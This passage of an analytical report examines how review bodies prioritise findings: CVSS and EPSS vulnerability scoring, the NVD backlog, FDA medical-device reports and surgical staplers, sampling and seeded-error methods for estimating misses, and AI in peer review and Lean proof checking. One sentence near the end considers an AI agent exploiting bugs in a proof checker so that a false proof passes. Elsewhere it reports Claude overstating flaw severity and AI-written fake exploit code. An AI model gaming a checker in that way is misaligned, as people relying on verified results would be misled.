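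It helps to compare the tools on both coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and precision, the share of selected flaws that are exploited. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by EPSS's developers, reports that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would cover 82% of exploited flaws but would mean fixing 58% of all published flaws. The third version of EPSS achieved the same coverage by selecting 7.3% of published flaws, about an eighth as many.

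An independent test was less encouraging. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They let CVSS and EPSS each select 5% of the flaws, then counted how many of these CISA added to the KEV catalog in the next 180 days:

| | Mid-March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
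| Flaws each tool selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40 flaws from 2025, so both tools beat chance, and EPSS clearly did better than the other. The 2026 figures are too small to show which tool is better. Even in 2025, a team following EPSS would have checked about 120 flaws for each one that attackers later used. Doubling the number of flaws selected would have raised the number EPSS caught only from 16 to 20.

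The two studies tested different tasks. The developers' test covered CVEs of all ages, including old flaws with a long record of attacks, which are relatively easy to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that were already in the KEV catalog after 30 days, so they tested only whether a score could identify new targets, which is harder. Their count also misses attacks that CISA never listed. A team deciding which of this month's flaws to read has a task closer to identifying new targets.

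CVSS also gives many flaws the same score, which is a problem at high volume. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but there were only 1,678 places for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave the places to the flaws published first. Depending on how a team broke the tie, ranking by CVSS could have caught from three to nine of the 40 exploited flaws.

### Combining the tools

Because each tool leaves something out, a combination should work better. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. Its directive uses a version of SSVC with four questions:

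- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Could attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control?

In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. The question about internet access adds information that no central score can include, because the same flaw is more urgent on a public website than on an isolated machine.

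VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of CVEs had SSVC ratings, so agencies would have to assess by hand whether attacks using the rest could be automated and what their impact would be. Still, combining evidence has helped the drug-safety staff who use vigiRank.

### Waiting for proof

A list of known attacks is precise because someone has already been attacked, but this also means that a flaw is listed only after an attack. According to VulnCheck's February figures, 56.4% of the flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025 were discovered because attackers were already using them. The KEV catalog still protects organisations that attackers haven't reached yet, but only if CISA learns of the attack.

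Ranking by risk can miss flaws that attackers are already using if it relies on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which often doesn't list them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded attacks on its decoy machines that used 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed. NIST's priority groups have the same weakness where they rely on the catalog.

Predictions can flag a flaw before its exploitation is confirmed, but the probabilities are often too low to trigger action. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws they studied from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog had ever received a probability above 50% from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) before CISA listed them. A team that acted only on probabilities above 50% would therefore not have acted on most of these flaws before they were listed.

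A flaw with a low probability of exploitation can still rank high, because most flaws score even lower. In an example from Martinuz and Ceravolo, EPSS gave CVE-2025-68613 a 3.5% chance of exploitation a week after publication, which placed it in the top 5%. After 30 days the estimate was 64%, and CISA listed the flaw about two months later. A team with limited capacity does better to start with the highest-ranked flaws than to wait for a flaw to reach a fixed score.

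### Scores that depend on the scorer

The same flaw's CVSS score moved in the opposite direction, from 9.9 to 8.8. An outside organisation had given the first score, but by day 30 the NVD had added its own, which Martinuz and Ceravolo's method preferred. The 1.1-point drop moved the flaw, which attackers would later use, from near the top of the ranking to below the 3,984 flaws in the group that scored 9.8 or more at that point.

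Small scoring disagreements, like those in the inspector general's test, matter most when many flaws score close to the cut-off, as they do with CVSS.

Teams can't avoid the problem by using only the NVD's scores, because the NVD hasn't scored most flaws. Outside organisations supplied the scores for about 63% of the flaws in the 2025 group. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed those scores, ranking by CVSS caught only one exploited flaw instead of five. NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that arrive with a score, so rankings now depend even more on the organisations that submit those scores.

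### Writing for the score

Once senders know which features move a finding to the top, they have a reason to include them. In the earlier example, the body catches 40 of 50 serious findings by reading its top 200, of which 160 are not serious. If the senders of another 400 ordinary findings learn to imitate the features that the ranking rewards, the top group grows to 600 findings that look equally urgent, including the same 40 serious ones. Staff still have time to read only 200, so they catch about 13 serious findings, little better than choosing at random.

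AI makes such imitation easy, and it can mislead a ranking even if nobody intends it to. EPSS uses public exploit code as one of its clues because attackers can copy it. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake exploit code written by AI is now common for well-known flaws. Keeping the clue reliable therefore takes expert time. VulnCheck's researchers had examined more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August to sort the real from the fake. There is no evidence that people post fakes to raise EPSS scores, and nobody has measured how much the fakes affect those scores.

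People inside an institution can distort its rankings too. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, the speaker notes that each division of a regulator tends to argue that its own work is high-risk, because that brings in more resources. Officials who fear a failure while they are in charge also push ratings up. A regulator may instead label only as many risks "high" as its staff can handle, so a staff shortage makes the danger look smaller than it is.

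### No data from the bottom of the list

Ranking can also make its own mistakes hard to detect. Suppose an organization ranks anonymous reports low because few of them have proved serious. If staff then stop reading them, the organization's records will contain no new serious anonymous reports, whatever the reports say. Anyone who updates the ranking from those records will rank anonymous reports lower still.

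Software teams can check their rankings better than most, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw that was ranked near the bottom. But records of known attacks depend partly on which products people monitor. Garrity links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to plugins for WordPress, a tool for building websites, after specialist security firms began filing many more CVEs for them. A model trained on those records may learn to rank flaws higher in closely monitored products.

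Testing whether attacks on a flaw work would be another source of feedback. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automating such tests, notes that no automated system yet feeds the results back into the rankings at scale.

Reviewing old risk assessments can help. Black and Baldwin describe regulators who did this after a year and found that supervisors had overrated firms' internal controls by about 30%. One regulator then changed the weight it gave to those ratings. But such checks only correct scores for firms that someone has assessed, so an organisation also needs to sample findings it would normally leave unread.

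### Is risk-based regulation a good idea?

Regulators have argued about these problems for longer than software teams have. In 2005 the Hampton Review, a report for the British government, recommended that all UK regulators base their enforcement on risk, and this later became a legal duty. The basic case is hard to dispute, because no regulator can enforce every rule at every firm and officials always have to choose where to look. A risk framework makes them state their reasons, which lets others challenge the choice.

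Some evidence also suggests that regulators can safely do less at low-risk sites. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) cites research in which longer gaps between inspections had little or no effect on how quickly firms' compliance declined.

Their main criticism is that, for everything else on the list, "low risk" in practice means "low priority", which depends on the regulator's workload as much as on the danger. A site may have a low rating partly because it has good managers, and the rating becomes wrong if they leave. Another site may handle nothing very dangerous now but could change its process before the next review.

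Small harms can also add up. Suppose a factory releases 500 units of pollution into a river and 5,000 farms release one unit each. A regulator that ranks individual sites will put the factory first and every farm at the bottom. If it ranks activities instead, farming comes first, with ten times the factory's pollution. The data are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on what the regulator counts as one item. Drug-safety agencies partly avoid this problem by adding up reports before they rank anything.

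Black and Baldwin surveyed staff at environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland and found that most handled low-risk sites much as they handled high-risk ones, but with fewer or lighter inspections. Staff thought their agencies were generally good at noticing changes in risk, but many said this was difficult and often happened only after a complaint. Senior staff were less satisfied than field officers with their agencies' performance.

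The 2007–2009 financial crisis is the best-known failure of ranking by risk. The UK's financial regulator rated the risks of individual firms and paid too little attention to risks that built up across the financial system. Ranking wasn't the only cause. The government also wanted light regulation, and the regulator would have met strong resistance if it had restrained the banks earlier. More staff working from the same firm-by-firm ratings might still have missed the danger.

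Better data can't settle every question about priorities. Noise and smells usually do little damage to the environment, yet residents may care about them more than about a chemical they can't detect. Baldwin and Black argue in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (2016) that deciding which risks to address involves "inescapably normative and political choices". The priority rule has the same limit, because someone has to decide how much each kind of harm counts.

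These problems don't justify reviewing findings in order of arrival. Black and Baldwin divide low risks according to whether they could change or accumulate, and whether they stay low only because someone is managing them well. A review body could divide the findings it leaves unread in a similar way. For software flaws, it could leave a minor bug in an isolated program alone, but have software move a flaw up the list when its EPSS probability jumps or more of the organisation's machines start using the affected product. These checks need no reviewer time until something changes, but they catch only the kinds of change that someone thought to monitor.

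## What slips through, and how can a body find out?

A review body can miss a real problem in four main ways:

- Triage ranks a serious finding so low that nobody reads it.
- Someone reads it, but too late to prevent the harm.
- The problem shows up only as a pattern across many findings that each look unimportant.
- Reviewers accept a false finding as true, as when a conference publishes a paper with invented references.

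Medical devices provide some of the best-documented examples, because auditors and journalists have examined how the FDA handles reports about them.

### Serious reports with the wrong label

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. They label each report as a death, an injury or a malfunction. According to the trade publication MD+DI (2016), a former FDA manager said the agency read the death reports first and could take weeks or months to reach the rest. The FDA replied that other factors besides the label also affect the order.

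Some reports of patient deaths are filed under the wrong category. AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration* summarises a study in which researchers used software to find medical device reports where the patient had died. About 17% of these events were in a category other than death. Some of those choices may have been defensible, because a patient can die for reasons unrelated to the device. But the manufacturer chooses the category and has a reason to prefer a milder one.

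### Reports that staff read late or not at all

In 2009 the US health department's inspector general examined how the FDA had handled device reports from 2003 to 2007 (summarised in Shapiro, 2010, *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform*). Ordinary reports, which manufacturers had to file within 30 days, rose from 64,784 to 140,698 a year. The FDA assigned only 10% of malfunction reports to analysts, who read fewer than a third of those within 30 days and fewer than half within 60.

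Volume doesn't explain all of the delay. Manufacturers had five days to report the most urgent problems, and by 2007 the FDA received only 54 such reports a year. Its analysts read 6% of them within five days. The NVD also had delays with flaws in the KEV catalog, which NIST prioritized without setting a deadline.

Reports can also reach the agency late, and faster review can't make up for that delay. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) describes a study of manufacturers' device reports in which 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days.

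Shapiro, a lawyer, concluded that the FDA should stop requiring malfunction reports because the agency hardly used them and they made up most of the reports it received. The history of surgical staplers suggests that malfunction reports can matter even when each one looks routine.

### Why the FDA let companies report in bulk

The FDA had been overloaded with device reports since the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) 1997 report *Medical Device Reporting* found that the agency had left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years. Device makers, device users and the FDA itself told GAO that many reports in the system might not be needed to find problems.

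In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, recalled that about 15 staff reviewed thousands of reports a month. Many were so similar that he called the work "mind-numbing". Kessler proposed that makers of certain devices send a spreadsheet of well-known problems every quarter, half-year or year. Reviewers could then look for new problems and sudden increases without reading every report.

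This became the alternative summary reporting programme, which ran from 1997 to June 2019. Companies still had to report nearly all deaths individually. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, defended the programme when the agency closed it. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, he said that the FDA had granted 108 exemptions and that the time saved let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

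The idea was reasonable. Drug-safety agencies also count reports first and read only some of them. But the device programme differed in two ways:

- The spreadsheets held dates, product names and codes for what went wrong, but no written account of the event. A reviewer who noticed something odd couldn't look up what had happened.
- The public couldn't see the data. The FDA says the format didn't fit its public database, MAUDE. From 2017 companies also had to file a public report giving the number of events in each spreadsheet.

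FDA's *MDR Data Files* contain more than six million summary records from the programme, although some only add details to earlier ones. Breast implants account for nearly half a million reports, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Few people outside the agency knew about the programme, and a former FDA commissioner told KFF Health News that he had never heard of it.

### What happened with surgical staplers

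Surgical staplers cut tissue and seal it with staples. If one fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. But the FDA kept staplers in its lowest risk class, along with tongue depressors and bandages.

The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation. He found no similar cases when he searched the FDA's public database. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while companies sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in spreadsheets.

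Over a longer period the difference was smaller. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* says the FDA received nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018, about 56,000 of them not public. These totals include reports filed under "staples" as well as "staplers", which experts described as two names for the same problem. A surgeon who searched only for "staplers" would therefore also have missed many public reports.

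The FDA began reviewing staplers soon after KFF Health News published its investigation in 2019. That May, an expert panel unanimously recommended moving them to a higher risk class. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* made the change in October 2021, so new staplers now need a review before companies can sell them.

The hidden spreadsheets do not explain the whole delay. The individual reports alone included 366 deaths and more than 9,000 serious injuries between 2011 and March 2018, according to the FDA. In a 2004 article on staplers that drew on the hidden data, FDA researcher Lori Brown counted more than 5,100 reports in the programme's first 28 months and called 112 publicly reported deaths a "reason for concern". The agency therefore had enough information to investigate much earlier. Publishing all the reports would also have let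 surgeons and hospitals see the scale of the problem and press for action.

Nobody can say how many injuries an earlier decision would have prevented. Surgeons use staplers in very many operations, and the reports don't show how often the devices fail. The new rules may also have changed little for some products. MedTech Dive reported that Medtronic told the panel it already treated its staplers as belonging to the higher class.

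The FDA still lets companies report some malfunctions in bulk, but under stricter conditions. The summaries are public, companies can't use them for deaths or serious injuries, and the FDA can ask for individual reports when it needs them. This keeps most of the time savings and lets outsiders check the counts.

### Exploited flaws that the NVD had not analysed

The NVD's backlog shows what can happen when other people's software depends on the missing work. After enrichment nearly stopped on 12 February 2024, VulnCheck counted how many newly published CVEs the NVD had not yet analysed. *The Real Danger Lurking in the NVD Backlog* (Garrity, 2024) gives the May figures, and *Danger is Still Lurking in the NVD Backlog* (Garrity, 2024) gives the September figures.

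| CVEs published since 12 February 2024 | Not analysed by 20 May | Not analysed by 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11,885 of 12,720 (93%) | 18,358 of 25,357 (72%) |
| Exploited, according to VulnCheck | 30 of 59 (51%) | 92 of 197 (47%) |

NIST's decision to analyze urgent flaws first helped, because exploited flaws were much more likely than others to have been analyzed. Even so, the number of exploited flaws still awaiting analysis tripled in four months.

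These counts show how many flaws were both exploited and unanalysed on a given day, not how many attacks the backlog made possible. Attackers may have used some of the flaws before the NVD could have done anything. VulnCheck also counts more flaws as exploited than CISA does, so NIST couldn't have found all of them in the KEV catalog. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to stress the gaps in the free database.

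By April 2026, NIST could say that its backlog contained no flaws from the KEV catalog. The backlog could still contain exploited flaws, because the catalog omits 63% of the 4,303 that the security company Securin lists as exploited. Securin also says that attackers are using 10,605 flaws that NIST has given low priority, but this can't be right, because it is more than twice the number the company lists as exploited. The larger figure probably counts flaws for which someone has written working attack code.

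If nobody has added a product name to a CVE record, a scanner that relies on the NVD finds no match. Its report then looks the same as it would for a machine without the flaw, so the security team has no reason to look further.

Securin's *Missing in Action* describes two flaws already in the KEV catalog for which the NVD took 23 days to add the affected products. Federal agencies had two weeks to fix such flaws, so an agency that depended on NVD product data could have missed the deadline without knowing it had the vulnerable software.

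Energy Central's 2025 post *Is the NVD digging out of the deep hole it dug* estimates that a normal search of the NVD by product would miss about half of the CVEs published since February 2024. The effect on an organisation depends on its tools. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* says that the company doesn't use the NVD to develop its scanners' checks. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General concluded that the NVD's delays made critical flaws more likely to go unfixed, but it didn't estimate how many had.

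### Checking a sample of unread findings

Outsiders uncovered much of what is known about these misses. A review body can look for its own misses by reviewing in full a random sample of the findings it has set aside.

Suppose that staff check 300 unread findings and none is serious. If a share p of all the unread findings were serious, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be:

(1 − p)^300

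If 1% of the findings were serious, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them, and that chance falls as the share of serious findings rises. So when a sample of 300 contains no serious findings, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the share that are serious. A quick way to estimate this bound is to divide three by the sample size.

A bound of 1% can still leave many serious findings. The table applies the same calculation to 29,000 unread findings, slightly more than the NVD's backlog at the end of 2025, and assumes that each check takes half an hour:

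| Findings sampled, none serious | Upper bound | Serious findings that could remain | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 860 | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 290 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 87 | 500 hours |

Whether 290 is acceptable depends on the harm each one could do. That number might be tolerable for minor software bugs but not for reports of deaths.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when software helps them find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. They sample the documents that the software rejected and count how many were relevant. Even a low rate can mean that they missed a large share of the relevant documents. For example, if 1% of 29,000 rejected documents are relevant, the software wrongly rejected 290. If the lawyers found only 290 relevant documents in the rest of the collection, they missed half of the total.

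Sampling also relies on reviewers judging the sampled findings correctly. If they recognise only 80% of serious ones, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with about 360 serious findings in the pile, not 290, so it makes sense to give the sample to the most experienced reviewers and let them take their time.

Reviewing a small sample is a poor way to find patterns. According to MD+DI, the FDA's system picked one in ten malfunction reports at random for review. If a new defect produced 20 reports, analysts would see two of them on average and would have only about a 32% chance of seeing three or more. Software that counted every report would find all 20. The FDA could have used the sample to get a good estimate of how many serious reports it was leaving unread, but the inspector general found no evidence that the agency used device reports systematically.

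A body can identify late reviews without sampling by comparing the date each finding arrived with the date someone reviewed it. The calculation has to include findings that are still waiting. If staff have reviewed 60 findings in ten days each and another 40 have been waiting for 90 days, the average for finished reviews alone would be ten days.

### Planting known errors

To find out how often reviewers overlook a problem, a body can add cases whose answers it already knows. These are called seeded errors. Adding them at intake tests the triage step as well as the reviewers.

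Suppose a body plants 50 serious findings. Triage sets ten of them aside, reviewers read the other 40, and they recognise 32, so the process catches 64%. If staff also found 160 real problems in the same period, the estimated total is 160 ÷ 0.64 = 250, which means they missed about 90. Triage set aside roughly 50 of these, and reviewers overlooked the other 40. Perfecting either step alone would catch about 40 more problems. Perfect triage would not recover all 50 that had been set aside, because reviewers would still overlook a fifth of them.

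The estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 planted cases. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 49% or as high as 77%, which would mean between about 50 and 165 missed problems.

The planted cases have to resemble real ones. If they are too easy, detection will look better than it is. They can test only the kinds of problem that someone thought to include. They also need to be rare, since reviewers seem to search more successfully when they often find something. For this reason, one study spread 100 old mammogram cases over nine months of radiologists' normal work.

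Planting false findings can show how often reviewers accept them. A vulnerability database could submit a few invented flaws to the organisations that assign CVE numbers and count how many are given one. It would have to withdraw them before publication, or security teams would waste time on them.

### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many problems nobody has found.

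Suppose one reviewer finds 40 problems in a set of documents, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If that reviewer also finds half of all the problems, the 30 they found are half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different problems, so about ten remain.

The method works only if the second reviewer is no more likely to find a problem the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Two AI tools with similar training probably won't meet this condition, because problems that are easy for one to find tend to be easy for the other.

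Suppose there are 100 real problems, 50 that AI tools usually find and 50 that they usually don't. Each tool finds 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 50 in total. They have about 41 in common, and the formula gives:

50 × 50 ÷ 41 ≈ 61

The tools have found 59 different problems between them, so the estimated number left is only two, but the actual number is 41. If the two tools were identical, they would find the same 50 problems, and the estimate would be zero.

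Maintainers who receive many duplicate reports may conclude that their code has few flaws left, when the duplicates come mainly from people using similar tools. Pairing an AI tool with a person who works differently should give a better estimate of how many flaws remain, though some flaws are hard for both to find. If one reviewer looks only for memory errors and the other only for weak passwords, their findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

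### Who publishes these measurements?

Drug safety has something close to a published miss rate. The study of reporting rules in EudraVigilance reported how many known side effects the software failed to flag. That count leaves out harms nobody has discovered yet, which are the ones agencies most need to find.

NIST publishes how many NVD records it has enriched and how many are waiting. Its April 2026 announcement doesn't mention sampling the "Not Scheduled" group to see what the new criteria miss. Anthropic's dashboard gives the share of reviewed findings that were valid, which measures precision but doesn't measure how many flaws its models missed.

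In peer review, the NeurIPS experiments measured how often two committees disagreed, but not which committee was right. Researchers have also planted a flaw in a paper and counted invented references in accepted papers. Like the studies of device reports and mammograms, these were separate projects, not routine checks, so they can't show whether misses are rising as AI adds to reviewers' workload.

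A review body could find out whether more serious findings are slipping through by repeating the same sample every year, but the samples would have to be fairly large. If the share of serious findings in the unread tier doubled from 1% to 2%, the body would need to check about 2,300 findings each time to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At half an hour each, that is about 1,150 hours a year, or most of one reviewer's working time.

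## Can AI do the checking?

AI can already do some of the checking, but the evidence differs across three tasks. Sorting means choosing which findings people should read first. Judging means deciding whether a finding is right and how much it matters. Proving means using a mechanical procedure, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that a finding is correct.

### How good are AI judgements?

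Most tests of AI judgement come from peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split each review into individual criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of these. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the importance of the correct ones and, for those with any importance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

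| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms were worth an author's time. The other two models did about as well as the best human on the combined measure.

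The table shows rates, which favour short reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. The top-rated humans received 544 ratings of "correct, important and well supported", and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got more useful criticism in total from the best human. The limit may not have raised the AI's rate much, though. In a later test with AI raters, a newer model's share of good criticisms didn't fall when it could make up to 15 instead of five.

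The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common was not knowing what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis, but physicists at CERN keep those details internally and nobody expects them in a paper. The AI reviewers also criticised papers for omitting things that were in them. Claude Opus 4.5 said an air-quality paper ignored a known bias, although the paper included an equation to correct it. But the AI reviewers often checked statistics and source code more thoroughly than people did. One scientist admitted rarely reading the code because it takes too long.

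The AI reviewers also tended to repeat each other. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from humans. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things human reviewers had criticised, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. This is why the researchers advised adding AI reviewers to a human panel instead of replacing it. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct.

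All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones seem to be more accurate. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers. GPT-5.5 and a group of former journal editors judged the reviews without knowing which were AI-written. The AI reviews did better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

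An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. A bigger limitation is that the service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should publish it. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the papers improved. They cite two other recent comparisons, which disagree. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than AI did about 119 articles at BMJ Open. In the other, editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

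### What happened when conferences tried it

The AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in its 2026 full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote them all in less than a day, for under $1 a paper.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for spotting technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and for making technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

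Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted problem. The system caught 64% of the problems, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of problems with how a paper presented its significance. An earlier stage of the system had caught 53% of the significance problems, so the system dropped some of them when it assembled the final review.

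Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The trial shows that AI reviews can keep up with the number of submissions, but it didn't test whether a conference could manage with fewer people, because it kept all the human reviewers.

In late 2024, ICLR tried a more modest use of AI while reviewing papers for its 2025 conference. Its system read human reviews and privately suggested improvements when a comment was vague or rude, or asked about something the paper already explained. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which reviews would get suggestions. They reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that 26.6% of reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group.

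Two researchers who didn't know which version of each review was the original preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions, so the average benefit was smaller. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The suggestions cost about 50 cents a review and made some reviews clearer, but they meant more work for busy reviewers.

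### Can AI sort the queue?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the scientists' rating job, which is close to what a triage tool does. They used 908 criticisms that two scientists had each rated:

| Question | Agreement between two scientists | Agreement between Claude Opus 4.7 and scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| How important is it? | 59.9% | 56.7% |
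| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The AI agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Both rates were high, but they would be fairly high even by chance, because most criticisms were correct. Two people who each called a random 90% of criticisms correct would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Judging how important a finding is is the hardest part of checking, and risk-based prioritisation depends on it. Anthropic's reviewers and open-source maintainers both found that Claude overstated the severity of software flaws. It is therefore safer to use AI for tasks such as grouping duplicates or spotting missing information, as drug-safety agencies already do, than for deciding that a finding is too minor to read.

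### When a machine can prove the finding

Checking proofs mechanically avoids much of this uncertainty. In the programming language Lean, a mathematical proof is code, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. This takes only computing time, however hard the proof was to find. Reviewers therefore spend almost no time on wrong proofs, whether they come from an expert, a beginner or an AI system.

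On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to get through it. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

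- The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several independent checkers confirmed this.

Several checkers are necessary because a checker can have bugs too. AI tools found some in Lean's kernel in 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a mathematical proof that its method is sound (De Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner, who created the checker with the soundness proof, has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in a checker unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

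People still have to check that the code proves the right thing. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version that also allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it. Lean would reject any proof of this version because it is false. A true statement that is weaker than the author's claim is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

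A reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code can easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with such code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state that theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For some theorems, checking the statement is a large job in itself. A recent formal proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of an area of algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

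People also have to decide whether a result matters and work out what it means. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) points out that Alpöge released a short note and the code, but no paper. Mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

A computer can also partly check a reported software flaw by trying to reproduce the crash. If a report includes a file that supposedly crashes a program, the computer can open the file in an isolated environment and check whether the program crashes. This test would have exposed the report sent to curl about a crash that never happened. But failing to reproduce a crash is weaker evidence than a failed proof, because the flaw may appear only in another version of the program or on another machine.

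A crash also doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Of the 45 findings that curl received from OSS Scanner, 41 were real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. Even a perfect test of whether each problem was real would have passed all 41, and someone would still have had to pick out the five vulnerabilities.

### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so combining systems helps because they miss different errors. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

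Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a combination of systems probably raises more of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that also includes unaltered papers, so that researchers can measure how often an AI reviewer reports errors that aren't there.

Adding more reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. If m equally good reviewers score a paper and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average score is as precise as that of this many independent reviewers:

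m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

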